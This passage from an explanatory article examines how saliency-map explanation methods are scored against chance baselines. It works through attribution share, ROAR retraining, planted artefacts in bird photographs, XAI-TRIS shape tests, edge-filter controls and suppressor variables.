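For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a region that covers 40 per cent of it and scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (so $c$ is 0.58), the standard deviation of the share is only 0.13 percentage points. For a map made of 49 large blocks, like the 7 by 7 grid that Grad-CAM produces, it is about 4 points. A share of 42 per cent would therefore be almost impossible for a map of random pixels but unremarkable for one of random blocks.

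### The "50 per cent" baseline

An MIT News article on Zhou and colleagues' experiments, *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, said that most methods "barely reached a random baseline level of 50 percent". In the paper, however, the baseline varies with the size of the region. The paper plots the attribution share against region size and draws the random map as a diagonal line, so the baseline is 10 per cent for a region that covers a tenth of the image and 70 per cent for one that covers seven tenths. It is 50 per cent only for a region that covers half the image. The article's figure may have come from the accuracy of a classifier that guesses between two coin-toss labels, which is also 50 per cent.

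The same reasoning applies outside images. Zhou and colleagues trained a text classifier that had to rely on the articles "a" and "the", then looked at its attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. The articles received 8.6 per cent of the attention, only slightly above the 7.9 per cent expected by chance, which is their share of the words. If we wrongly assumed a baseline of 50 per cent, the result would look far below chance.

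### Converting between measures

Researchers report their results in several units. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, who put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs, use *relative importance*, the mean score inside the region divided by the mean score over the whole image. This is the attribution share divided by the area share:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in T}|s_i| \, / \, (aD)}{\sum_{i}|s_i| \, / \, D} = \frac{A}{a}$$

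Chance is therefore 1, whatever the size of the region. In Zhou and colleagues' bird experiments, GradientSHAP had an average share of 69 per cent at an average area share of 40 per cent, which gives a ratio of 1.73. Comparing the inside with the outside gives a larger number:

$$\frac{0.69 / 0.40}{0.31 / 0.60} \approx 3.3$$

So a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times the score of a pixel outside it. All three figures describe the same result, but "3.3 times" sounds much better than "69 per cent where 100 was expected".

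Relative importance is easy to compare with chance, but it doesn't show how far a map is from perfect, because the highest possible value, $1/a$, depends on the size of the region. In Clark and colleagues' study, the ratio was typically about 2 when the watermark was present. That would be a perfect score if the region covered half the image, but if it covered 5 per cent, 90 per cent of the weight would lie outside it.

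A published average share can be only roughly converted into an average ratio. Suppose one region covers 10 per cent of its image and gets a share of 50 per cent, while another covers 70 per cent and gets a share of 70 per cent. The ratios of share to area are 5 and 1, which average 3, but dividing the average share (60 per cent) by the average area (40 per cent) gives 1.5.

Some measures use only the highest-scoring pixels. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, a set of test images with planted geometric shapes, select as many top pixels as the region contains and compute precision, the fraction of them that lie inside. For a random selection the expected precision is $a$. Another common measure is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the selection and the region divided by the number in at least one of them. A random selection as large as the region shares about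 $a^2 D$ pixels with it, so the expected value is very nearly

$$\frac{a^2 D}{2aD - a^2 D} = \frac{a}{2 - a}$$

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, instead correlate the map with a mask that marks the pixels of a backdoor trigger. If the scores are not negative, this correlation is

$$\frac{A - a}{c \, \sqrt{a(1-a)}}$$

The correlation is zero exactly when the map is at chance, and negative when the map is below it. It also depends on $c$, so it penalises maps whose brightness is concentrated in specks. Suppose the region covers 40 per cent of the image and receives 69 per cent of the map's brightness. The correlation is 1 if the map has one uniform brightness inside the region and another outside, but only 0.3 if the brightness is so uneven that $c = 2$.

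| Measure | Chance level | Chance for a 40% region | Chance for a 10% region | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution share | $a$ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Relative importance | 1 | 1 | 1 | $1/a$ |
| Precision, selection as large as the region | $a$ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Intersection over union, same selection | $a/(2-a)$ | 0.25 | 0.053 | 1 |
| Correlation with the region | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

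For the earth mover's distance, one of the measures in *XAI-TRIS*, the chance score depends on the target region's position as well as its share of the image area. The measure treats the map as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape it into the target region. Clark and colleagues divide that work by the longest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1. On a square image, a map with equal scores everywhere gets about 0.73 if the target is a single pixel at the centre, but about 0.46 if the pixel is in a corner. A score of 0.7 is slightly worse than the uniform map's in the first case and much better in the second, so an experimenter has to compute the baseline for each region.

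### Which baseline is the harder test?

Researchers use several kinds of map that need no model. *XAI-TRIS* has four: random noise, the image itself treated as a map, and two edge filters. The Sobel filter estimates the first derivative of the brightness and the Laplace filter the second, so both give high scores where brightness changes sharply. A fifth option is a constant map. For attribution share, a constant map gives the same expected result as noise, without the scatter. (An entirely black map has no share, because its total weight is zero.)

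A saliency map can score higher than random noise just by following the structure of the image. Suppose a plain grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains a white square of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers 4 per cent of it. The simplest Laplace filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours, so it responds only along the border of the square, with half of the response inside the square and half outside. Its attribution share is therefore 50 per cent, or 12.5 times chance. That share would be the same if the network ignored the square completely.

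Photographs contain many other edges, so a real watermark won't stand out this much. But watermarks and pasted patches usually add edges, so an edge filter is a harder test than noise. To beat it, a method must put more weight on the planted feature than the feature's edges alone would attract. Casper and colleagues found that most of 16 saliency methods struggled to do this, even though the researchers had blurred the edges of their triggers.

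An edge filter is an easier baseline to beat than noise when the planted feature removes edges. For example, one of Zhou and colleagues' changes blurs the outer part of the photograph, and a filter that responds to sharp edges would tend to give that part less than its share of the image area. Because the right baseline depends on the feature, it is useful to report more than one.

The raw image is a useful baseline because many saliency methods multiply by the pixel values. Clark and colleagues separated its effect from that of edges by reversing the colour code, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the brightest. This did not change how the pictures looked. Their watermark brightens the area it covers, so when it is present, the raw image gives that area more weight under the usual code and less under the reversed one. The Laplace filter gives the same result under both codes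 because reversing them changes only the sign of each difference in brightness. Some saliency methods reversed along with the raw image and others did not, so neither baseline can represent all of them.

A map that scores no better than an edge filter may still depend on the model. A network that detects a watermark may rely on the edges of the letters, and a faithful map of that network would look like the output of an edge filter. Distinguishing it from a map that is independent of the model requires a second network that does not use the watermark, as in Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with hospital tags. If the second network's map is also bright at the watermark, the brightness comes from the image. Clark and colleagues trained such networks, and a comparison with them is more informative than any model-free baseline.

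### Luck of position

The chance level was derived for maps whose scores are unrelated to position, a condition real maps rarely meet. A map may favour the centre of every image, perhaps because photographers usually put the subject there, and its overall score then depends on where the experimenter planted the feature.

A simple example is a map shaped like a pyramid, with a score of 1 at the centre of a square image that falls evenly to 0 at the edges. It uses neither the image nor the model. The central square that covers a quarter of the image receives

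$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 - 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.5$$

of the weight, twice the chance level. The surrounding frame covers 75 per cent of the image and gets the other half, well below chance. A strip along the top edge that covers 10 per cent gets only 2.8 per cent. An experimenter who darkened the middle of each photograph would conclude that this map works, while one who put a watermark along the top would conclude that it is much worse than random.

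Moving the planted feature around helps, but testing more images with the region in the same place does not, because the same luck recurs each time. An experimenter can also slide a finished map across the image by many amounts, wrapping it around at the edges, and recompute the share each time. The average over all shifts is exactly the area share. The spread of these shares shows how far a map this smooth can stray from chance by position alone, which pixel noise badly underestimates. This test still can't show whether a centre-weighted map was right for the wrong reason, which only a second network or a feature in another place can settle.

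### Worse than random after retraining

The best-known claim that saliency maps do no better than chance comes from a different kind of experiment. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. In this test, mentioned earlier, a map is good if a network retrained without the map's top pixels does worse. They replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in every image with the average colour.

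They used three collections of ordinary photographs (general objects, birds and food) and trained five networks for each condition. They also removed random pixels for comparison. On ImageNet, the collection of general objects, a network trained on intact photographs was 76.68 per cent accurate. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network still reached 63.53 per cent, while a network without retraining fell to 0.5 per cent.

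Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level. Removing their top pixels left the new networks more accurate than removing random ones. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better, but two of its variants beat random removal by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

The chance level here is the measured accuracy of a network trained on randomly damaged photographs. Unlike a planted-feature test, this test has no target region whose share of the image area could set the chance level.

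In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attributed much of the result to the signs of the pixels' scores. ROAR removes the most positive pixels first and the most negative last, even though strongly negative pixels may lie on the object. Suppose a network gives "cat" and "lynx" a probability of 50 per cent each, and pointed ears then add 1 to its score for "cat" and 2 to its score for "lynx". The probability of "cat" falls to 27 per cent, so a map of that probability would give the ears a negative score. After ROAR removes the rest of the animal, the ears remain, and a new network can learn to recognise cats by them.

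Cai and colleagues propose ranking pixels by absolute value, or keeping the top pixels instead of removing them. They reproduced the worse-than-random result for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three smaller image collections. When they kept the top pixels, Integrated Gradients performed best on all three.

Hooker and colleagues' data support part of this explanation. Squaring a score removes its sign, so the pixels are ranked by absolute value. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods without averaging, all three went from worse than random to slightly better. The sign therefore seems to explain why these methods fell below chance, but it doesn't explain the much larger advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

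Smoothness may explain some of the rest. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels, which a network may fill in from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a direct test on small photographs. Grad-CAM did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's proposed method, but smoothing the new method's maps made the results similar. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

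The revised tests also have a weakness. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds, and they count its win as support for the new procedure. But they fill the removed pixels with the same reference value that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour it. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied deletion tests without retraining and proved that the filling can decide the winner even for a linear model. If zeros replace the removed pixels, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods. If the experimenter adds random noise to those pixels instead, Gradient and SmoothGrad are. (Picard and colleagues call the filling a "baseline", which has nothing to do with a random map.)

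Some methods still did poorly after the revision. Cai and colleagues subtracted the accuracy left after removing the top pixels from the accuracy left after keeping only those pixels, and summed the difference over all levels of removal. For plain Gradient, the result was slightly negative on two of the three small collections. Integrated Gradients did well on ImageNet with a convolutional network, but on a Swin transformer, a newer type of image network, its curves were nearly indistinguishable from random.

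The explanation based on signs does not apply to most planted-feature tests. Zhou and colleagues and both of Clark's studies add up absolute scores, so a strongly negative pixel inside the target region raises the attribution share as much as a positive one. The tests also leave the image intact and train no second network that could use leftover pixels. Signs could still matter if a researcher averaged the three colour channels before taking absolute values, because opposite scores would cancel, or if the test counted only positive scores.

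Cai and colleagues also point out that a network need not use everything in an image that predicts the label, which is the general point behind Zhou and colleagues' objection to retraining. Assigning labels by coin toss largely removes this problem, because only the planted feature then predicts the label. If a map scores below the area share in such a test, the low score needs a different explanation.

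## What happened when artefacts were planted in bird photographs?

Zhou and colleagues ran their test on photographs of birds. They wanted to imitate a common problem in machine learning, in which a network does remarkably well on a very hard task and its developers later discover that it was using an artefact introduced when the images were collected.

To find a hard enough task, they trained a ResNet-34 on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most often. These were Brandt's and pelagic cormorants, long-tailed and pomarine jaegers, common and Forster's terns, and common ravens and fish crows. They then downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr, cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels, and used 1,000 per species for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. A ResNet-34 classifying all eight species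 got about 58 per cent of the test photographs right. It correctly identified only 40 of the 100 fish crows and mistook 37 for common ravens.

The artefact experiments used two species at a time. Every network was a ResNet-34 that started from random weights, not from weights already trained on ImageNet, as Zhou and colleagues explain. In all but the last experiment they reassigned the labels by coin toss. They then added an artefact to the images with the new label "positive" and left the others alone. They chose five artefacts that might plausibly slip into a dataset:

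| Artefact | What changes in the photograph | Strengths in the visibility experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Edge blur | Everything beyond a certain distance from the centre loses sharpness | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Central dimming | A disc in the middle gets darker, most of all at its centre | Brightness lowered by 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue stripe | The colours in a vertical stripe shift one way and then the other from top to bottom | Hue shifted by 0.05 to 0.25 |
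| Noise stripe | Some pixels in a vertical stripe take random colours | 2 to 10 per cent of the pixels in the stripe |
| Watermark | The letters "IMG" in white and four random digits in black appear somewhere inside a rectangle | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

As with the watermark's rectangle, the target region for the noise is the whole stripe, including the pixels that keep their colours.

The bird study tested five saliency methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP. LIME, the only perturbation-based method, ranked last. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, co-wrote the study. The study did not test propagation-based methods such as Layer-wise Relevance Propagation or Deconvolution, so it provides no evidence about how they perform.

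### How much weight fell on the artefact

For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random artefact. About 70 of them were more than 95 per cent accurate on new images, and the researchers scored maps only for these.

No method consistently put nearly all its attribution inside the target region. All the methods were tested on the same networks and regions, which covered 40 per cent of the image on average, so chance level was 40 per cent for each method. GradientSHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its attribution inside the regions, and LIME did worst, with 49 per cent. Zhou and colleagues think LIME's segmentation probably failed to separate the altered pixels from the rest.

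The results also depended heavily on the artefact. To compare them, it helps to imagine that a map spreads some of its weight evenly over the whole image and puts the rest inside the target region. With an attribution share $A$ and an area share $a$, this extra weight is

$$\frac{A - a}{1 - a}$$

which is 0 for a map at chance and 1 for a perfect map. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published averages, so it is approximate.

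| Method and artefact | Attribution share | Area share | Extra weight in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, all artefacts | 69% | 40% | 48% |
| GradientSHAP, watermark | 82% | 31% | 74% |
| GradientSHAP, edge blur | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| LIME, all artefacts | 49% | 40% | 15% |
| Average of the five methods, watermark | 56% | 31% | 36% |
| Average of the five methods, edge blur | 45% | 36% | 14% |

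GradientSHAP's lead almost disappears on blurred images. If the averages give the five methods equal weight, the other four averaged about 50 per cent on the watermark, 32 points behind GradientSHAP, and about 45 per cent on edge blur, only 2 or 3 points behind. A developer who chose GradientSHAP for its overall average would gain a lot if the hidden artefact was a watermark but very little if it was a blur.

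Watermarks were the easiest artefact for the methods to detect and blurs the hardest. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because watermarks, unlike blurs, resemble objects. Earlier research had found that convolutional layers learn to detect objects even without being trained to.

### Did any method do worse than chance?

MIT News reported that some methods did worse than the random baseline "in some instances", but didn't name the methods or the artefacts. All five methods in the table have averages above chance, and even the lowest, LIME's, is above 40 per cent. Any below-chance results must therefore come from particular networks or particular combinations of method and artefact.

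The article's mistaken baseline of 50 per cent makes the claim harder to interpret, because LIME's 49 per cent and the five methods' 45 per cent on edge blur would both fall below it. The paper concludes, more cautiously, that none of the methods could consistently detect that a network was using an artefact.

### Would a simpler map have done as well?

The bird study's only control was a random map, which is easy to beat. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for networks that detect AI-generated images, argues that researchers should instead compare a saliency method with the best trivial control. Two trivial maps could produce some of the pattern found in the bird study.

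An edge filter should also do well on watermarks and badly on blurs, so the difference in results between the two artefacts does not prove that the methods detect what the network uses.

The other is a map that favours the centre of every image. If a blur covered the outer 36 per cent of a photograph, the pyramid-shaped map from the previous section would put only about 12 per cent of its weight there. If saliency maps have even a mild preference for the centre, they will score too low on edge blur and too high on central dimming.

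No well-known replication of the bird experiments adds such controls. Among recent studies, Clark and colleagues' experiment with watermarked images of cats and dogs comes close. They trained some networks on images where the watermark predicted the class, some on images where it didn't, and some on images without watermarks. In an example they show, the watermark stood out in the maps from all five of their methods, whichever kind of network they used. They also compared the main pattern of variation in each method's maps with the pattern from a Laplace edge filter. The two were similar for GradientSHAP, Integrated Gradients and one version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

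This makes GradientSHAP's 82 per cent on watermarks less impressive, since some of that weight might have gone there even if the network had ignored the watermark. But another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the edges can't explain all of that weight.

### Does the share rise as the network learns?

Zhou and colleagues also made saliency maps at intermediate stages of training. A network's accuracy starts at about 50 per cent. As it rises towards 100 per cent, the network must rely more and more on the artefact, because nothing else in the images predicts the coin-toss labels. The attribution share should therefore rise too.

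GradientSHAP showed the clearest rise, on watermarks. In the other combinations of method and artefact, the trend was either very slight or very noisy.

The photographs and their edges stay the same during training, and only the network changes. If GradientSHAP had merely traced the edges of the letters, we wouldn't expect the share to follow the accuracy. Because it did, we have good evidence that GradientSHAP's maps of watermarked images reflect the network to some extent, although we can't tell how much of the 82 per cent comes from the network and how much from the edges. We don't have similar evidence for the other combinations. Their average shares may be above chance, but they hardly change when the network goes from guessing to relying on the artefact.

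### Faint artefacts and obvious ones

A saliency map is most useful for finding an artefact that people would miss. Anyone who looks through a few hundred X-rays will notice a large timestamp. Zhou and colleagues made this point in a workshop version of the paper and tested whether the methods could find faint artefacts as well as obvious ones.

They trained another 100 networks, 20 for each artefact, in groups of five. Within each group, the artefact and the target region stayed the same while the artefact's strength varied over five levels. A good method should give about the same share at every level if the network relies on the artefact each time. However, LIME's segmentation might overlook a faint artefact, while the Gradient method might do better on one, because a network that depends on a faint signal has to be sensitive to small changes.

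The two descriptions of the results differ slightly. In the longer one, Zhou and colleagues write that GradientSHAP generally gave higher shares to more visible artefacts, LIME and Grad-CAM stayed roughly constant, and Gradient behaved differently on images with and without the artefact. In the workshop version, they report a consistent rise with visibility only for GradientSHAP on watermarks. Either way, the method with the best average did best on large watermarks, which people could most easily have found by themselves.

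Some of that rise may come from the image. Letters in a 15-pixel font cover more than four times the area of letters in a 7-pixel font and have longer edges, while the target rectangle stays the same size. A map that only highlighted edges would therefore also put more of its weight in the rectangle as the font grew.

The comparison also requires every network in a group to have learned the artefact. If a network failed to learn a tiny watermark, a low share would be the correct result. In the main experiment, about 30 of the 100 networks fell short of 95 per cent accuracy, so such failures are plausible.

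### When the species also predicts the label

In practice, images usually contain real evidence for the label as well as the artefact, as when the tumour and the timestamp both predict cancer. In their last image experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied $r$, the probability that an image keeps its original label, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As $r$ increases, the species better predicts the label. For each combination of the five artefacts and six values of $r$, they trained four networks, two on similar species and two on species that look quite different, such as fish crows and common terns. All 120 networks were more than 95 per cent accurate.

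Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values with two players to divide the credit between the artefact and the bird. Player $M$ is all the pixels in the target region and player $O$ is all the others. The value function is the network's expected accuracy $a$ when it is given only some of the pixels.

They did not measure this by blacking out pixels, because a network may behave strangely on blacked-out images. Instead, they treated images that agree on the available pixels as indistinguishable. The network answers for one such image, and they check its answer against the label of another. For a network with accuracy $p$ and equally common labels, the four possible teams have these values:

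- With no pixels, any image can stand in for any other, so $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$.
- With all the pixels, the network performs as usual, so $a(M \cup O) = p$.
- With only $M$, images that agree on the available pixels always have the same label, because the artefact appears on every positive image and no negative one. Swapping them changes nothing, so $a(M) = p$.
- With only $O$, the species is the best available clue, and it matches the label with probability $r$. So $a(O) \le r$.

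The Shapley value of $M$ is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second:

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2p - r - 0.5)$$

The two players' values add up to $p - 0.5$, the total gain over guessing. Dividing by this total gives the share of the credit that belongs to the target region:

$$\bar v(M) \ge \frac{2p - r - 0.5}{2p - 1}$$

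For a near-perfect network, $p$ is close to 1 and the lower bound is $1.5 - r$.

With $r = 0.7$ and a perfect network, the target region raises the accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it joins first, a gain of 0.5. If it joins second, the other pixels have already brought the accuracy to at most 0.7, so it adds at least 0.3. Its average gain is therefore at least 0.4 out of a total of 0.5, or at least 80 per cent of the credit, which leaves at most 20 per cent for the other pixels. For a network with 95 per cent accuracy, the lower bound for the target region is 78 per cent.

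At $r = 0.5$ the target region must get all the credit. At $r = 1$ it must get at least half, because either the artefact or the bird would be enough. Shapley values give the same even split in the two-pixel example.

GradientSHAP's share on watermarked images fell clearly as $r$ rose. In the watermark tests, Gradient also followed the predicted range, but only in images that contained a watermark. For the other artefacts, the shares hardly changed with $r$. The shares also showed no clear difference between similar and dissimilar species. Zhou and colleagues had expected one because they reasoned that a network could make better use of the bird when the species looked different, leaving less credit for the artefact.

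The workshop version calls the mismatch with Shapley values concerning, because the principles behind those values are widely accepted. But a map can fall outside the predicted range without being wrong, for three reasons.

First, $a(M) = p$ holds even if the network ignores the artefact. Suppose $r = 1$ and a network recognises the birds perfectly without using the watermark. A faithful map would put no weight on the watermark, but the formula still assigns the watermark at least half the credit. Zhou and colleagues call this consequence somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

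Second, accuracy depends only on the predicted class, while a saliency map explains the score. Let $w$ be 1 if the watermark is present and −1 if it is absent, and let $b$ be 1 for one species and −1 for the other. Suppose a network's score is $3w + 2b$, and it outputs "positive" when the score is above zero. Its output always follows the watermark, so it is perfectly accurate for every value of $r$. But the bird affects the score two-thirds as much as the watermark does, so a faithful map would give the watermark only 60 per cent of the weight, below the lower bound of 80 per cent at $r = 0.7$. The main experiment is harder to dispute because, when labels are set by coin toss, learning the $2b$ term does not help a network predict them.

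The third reason concerns the species. A perfect network always outputs the new label. If we draw two labels for the same photograph with $r = 0.7$, they agree with probability

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

So under the strict definition $a(O)$ is 0.58, not 0.7, and the target region gets 92 per cent of the credit. The figures are the same for terns and crows as for two kinds of tern. For a perfect network, the definition therefore predicts no difference between similar and dissimilar species, so finding none doesn't count against the saliency methods.

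A flat line isn't necessarily a failure either. A network might rely on an easy artefact and ignore the birds at every value of $r$, in which case the share should stay near 100 per cent. But the methods were already far below 100 per cent at $r = 0.5$, where the right answer is clear. A map with a constant share of 60 per cent would break the bound at $r = 0.8$ and satisfy it at $r = 0.9$ without having improved.

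### How far the results reach

The experiments used one network design, trained from scratch on 2,000 photographs at a time. Larger or pretrained networks may behave differently. The averages for single artefacts also come from few networks. With 100 networks and five artefacts chosen at random, about 14 networks per artefact would have passed the accuracy test if the failures were evenly spread.

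Zhou and colleagues mostly ran the methods with standard settings, as many people do, so their results depend on the software's defaults as well as on the ideas behind the methods. LIME's low score is the clearest case, since a finer segmentation, or one that cut the image into regular squares, might have isolated the stripes better.

The attribution share also treats the target region as a single block. A map that puts 82 per cent of its weight on the watermark's letters gets the same score as one that spreads that 82 per cent evenly over the watermark's whole rectangle, though only the first would lead a person straight to the watermark. So we can't tell from the share whether a person looking at the map would have noticed the artefact.

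The regions in the bird study were also large, covering an average of 40 per cent of the photograph. A timestamp of 60 by 12 pixels would cover only 1.4 per cent of a photograph of the same size. If it had the same ratio of attribution share to area share as the watermark's rectangle did with GradientSHAP, it would receive less than 4 per cent of the map's weight. The ratio might well be higher for a small region that the letters fill completely, but the experiments didn't test this.

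Each network also needed only one artefact to make its decision, which is simpler than most real cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the methods' problems may be less severe on natural images, since planted features tend to be artificial. But they argue that watermarks and similar artefacts occur in real collections, and that users should know about the methods' limitations anyway.

### Rehearsing on a network with a known artefact

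Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of the saliency method on networks with a planted feature before developers analyse the network they care about. For the cancer detector, a developer could take the hospital's own X-rays, assign the labels by coin toss, and print a small timestamp on the positive images. The developer would then train a network of the same design as the real one and confirm that it is nearly always right on new images. The saliency maps should put almost all their weight where the timestamp goes. Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a second network for comparison, trained on images where the timestamp is unrelated to the label.

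A rehearsal of this kind avoids several limits of the bird study, because the developer can use the right images, network design, settings and size of artefact, but it requires some extra training. Lee and colleagues' *XAI-Units* offers a less demanding first check and includes measures for scoring the methods. Its hand-built models cover behaviours such as interactions between features and features that cancel each other out. But a method that passes on these models might still fail on a hospital's X-rays.

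Planting artefacts is meant to show how well a method would find artefacts that nobody has thought of, but success with one artefact is weak evidence about another. GradientSHAP would have looked good in a test with watermarks and poor in one with blurs. A failure is more informative, because if a method misses an artefact that the network certainly uses, finding no artefacts in its map of the real network doesn't show that the network uses none.

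Saliency maps cannot locate some artefacts. Serena Booth, who co-wrote the bird study, told MIT News that a network might pick up on something people can't perceive, such as the resolution of an image. Resolution affects every pixel, so a map has no particular region to highlight.

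## Do the methods beat chance on simple planted shapes?

Photographs contain edges, familiar layouts and real objects, which complicate the results for birds. An experimenter can avoid most of this by drawing the images from scratch, as Clark and colleagues did for *XAI-TRIS*, the test images mentioned earlier. The geometric shapes planted in them are Tetris pieces. In the simplest version, one class has a T-shaped piece, the other has an L-shaped piece, and the rest of the image is random noise. The noise is of the same kind in both classes, so a network that ignored the pieces would be right only half the time.

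### Twelve problems from two shapes

Each image measures 64 by 64 pixels. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, a paper on a testing platform that includes these images, give the basic recipe:

$$x = \alpha \, a + (1 - \alpha) \, \eta$$

Here $a$ is a picture of the piece with slightly blurred edges, $\eta$ is the background, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the piece stands out. There are four tasks:

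| Task | What the images contain |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
| Multiplicative | The same pieces in the same places, but the piece weakens the background inside it instead of being added to it |
| Moved and rotated | A thinner T or L anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees |
| XOR | Both pieces in every image, each either added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the two have the same sign |

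The linear task needs only a weighted sum of the pixels. The XOR task is harder because neither piece alone indicates the class. The T, for example, is added to half the images of each class and subtracted from the other half.

Each task comes with three backgrounds, which makes twelve problems. In white noise, every pixel is independent of its neighbours. In smoothed noise, nearby pixels have similar values. The third background is cropped photographs from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues used three types of model: logistic regression (which classifies by a weighted sum of pixels), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They tested sixteen saliency methods against the four model-free maps described earlier (noise, the raw image and two edge filters).

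The target region is the pixels that belong to the pieces. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it covers the positions of both the T and the L, since a missing T is as informative as a visible L. Each piece has four squares, each 8 pixels wide, so two pieces cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, or 12.5 per cent. In the moved and rotated task, a single piece with squares 4 pixels wide covers 1.6 per cent. Blurring the edges makes both regions larger, but chance is still far lower in the moved and rotated task.

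### Where the edge filters win

Clark and colleagues report in *EXACT* that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines and can do worse than simple edge filters. They also found that the same method could produce different maps for equally accurate models of different designs.

Some methods did worse on the convolutional network than on logistic regression. When Clark and colleagues averaged the maps over many images, the results were messier for backgrounds of smoothed noise than for white noise. LIME did better on a smaller version of the test, with images of 8 by 8 pixels, possibly because it then had at most 64 pixels to hide or show instead of 4,096.

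In a later study, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) show more exactly where the edge filters do better. They repeated the linear, XOR, and moved and rotated tasks with white and smoothed noise, using 40,000 images per problem and networks that were all more than 90 per cent accurate. They tested LIME, several gradient-based methods, DeepLIFT, and their own method, PatternLocal.

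On moved and rotated pieces in smoothed noise, PatternLocal did much better than the other saliency methods, but it matched or did worse than the Sobel and Laplace filters, which don't use the network. In the paper's example maps from the other five problems, the filters failed to mark the pieces.

The filters succeed because the experimenters smoothed the background over a width of 10 pixels but blurred the pieces over only 1.5 pixels. The Laplace filter estimates a second derivative, which grows with the inverse square of the width, so for the same change in brightness it responds about $(10/1.5)^2 \approx 44$ times more strongly to the edge of a piece than to the background. In white noise, every pixel differs sharply from its neighbours, so the filter responds everywhere. In the linear task, it also cannot mark where the other piece would have been.

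Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of LIME, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and PatternLocal by comparing maps with the right answer on a separate set of images. This gave the methods an advantage they would lack in real use, because someone looking for an unknown artefact has no right answer to tune against.

### Pixels that help without predicting

Smoothed noise causes another difficulty, which two pixels are enough to show. Let $s$ be the signal, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let $d$ be random noise. The pixels are

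$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The second pixel contains only noise, so it is useless for guessing the class by itself. But it reveals exactly how much noise is in the first pixel. The best model subtracts one from the other:

$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

If $d$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a model that uses only $x_1$ is right 84 per cent of the time. A model that uses both pixels is always right, so $x_2$ is a suppressor.

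The derivatives of the best model are 1 and −1, so the Gradient method gives both pixels the same absolute score. If the target region is $x_1$, it gets 50 per cent of the weight and covers 50 per cent of the image, so the map is exactly at chance even though it describes the model correctly.

Other methods also give the suppressor a nonzero score. Suppose $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, so the pixels are 4 and 3 and the model's output is 1. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, occlusion with black, and the basic rule of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation all give scores of 4 and −3, so the suppressor gets 43 per cent of the total absolute score.

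*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for many popular methods on a similar two-feature problem. Many of them give the suppressor a nonzero score, but some give it zero because they account for how the features vary together in the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes an earlier proof that the scores from gradient-based methods and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation reduce to the model's weights if the model is linear. One cannot tell from the weights alone whether a pixel supplies the signal or removes noise from another pixel.

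*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses an image version of the two-pixel problem. In an 8 by 8 image, the signal is two blobs on the left, and a distractor unrelated to the class is two blobs along the top. The signal and distractor overlap in the top-left corner, so the top-right blob contains no signal but indicates how much of the distractor is in the corner. Many popular methods scored poorly on these images.

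In *XAI-TRIS*, smoothed noise creates suppressors around the pieces. The noise in a background pixel just outside a T resembles the noise just inside it, so a network can use the outer pixel to estimate and subtract the inner noise. This doesn't work with white noise, because each pixel's noise is independent.

A suppressor can even push a faithful map below chance. Gjølbye and colleagues use a problem with three pixels and two signals:

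$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

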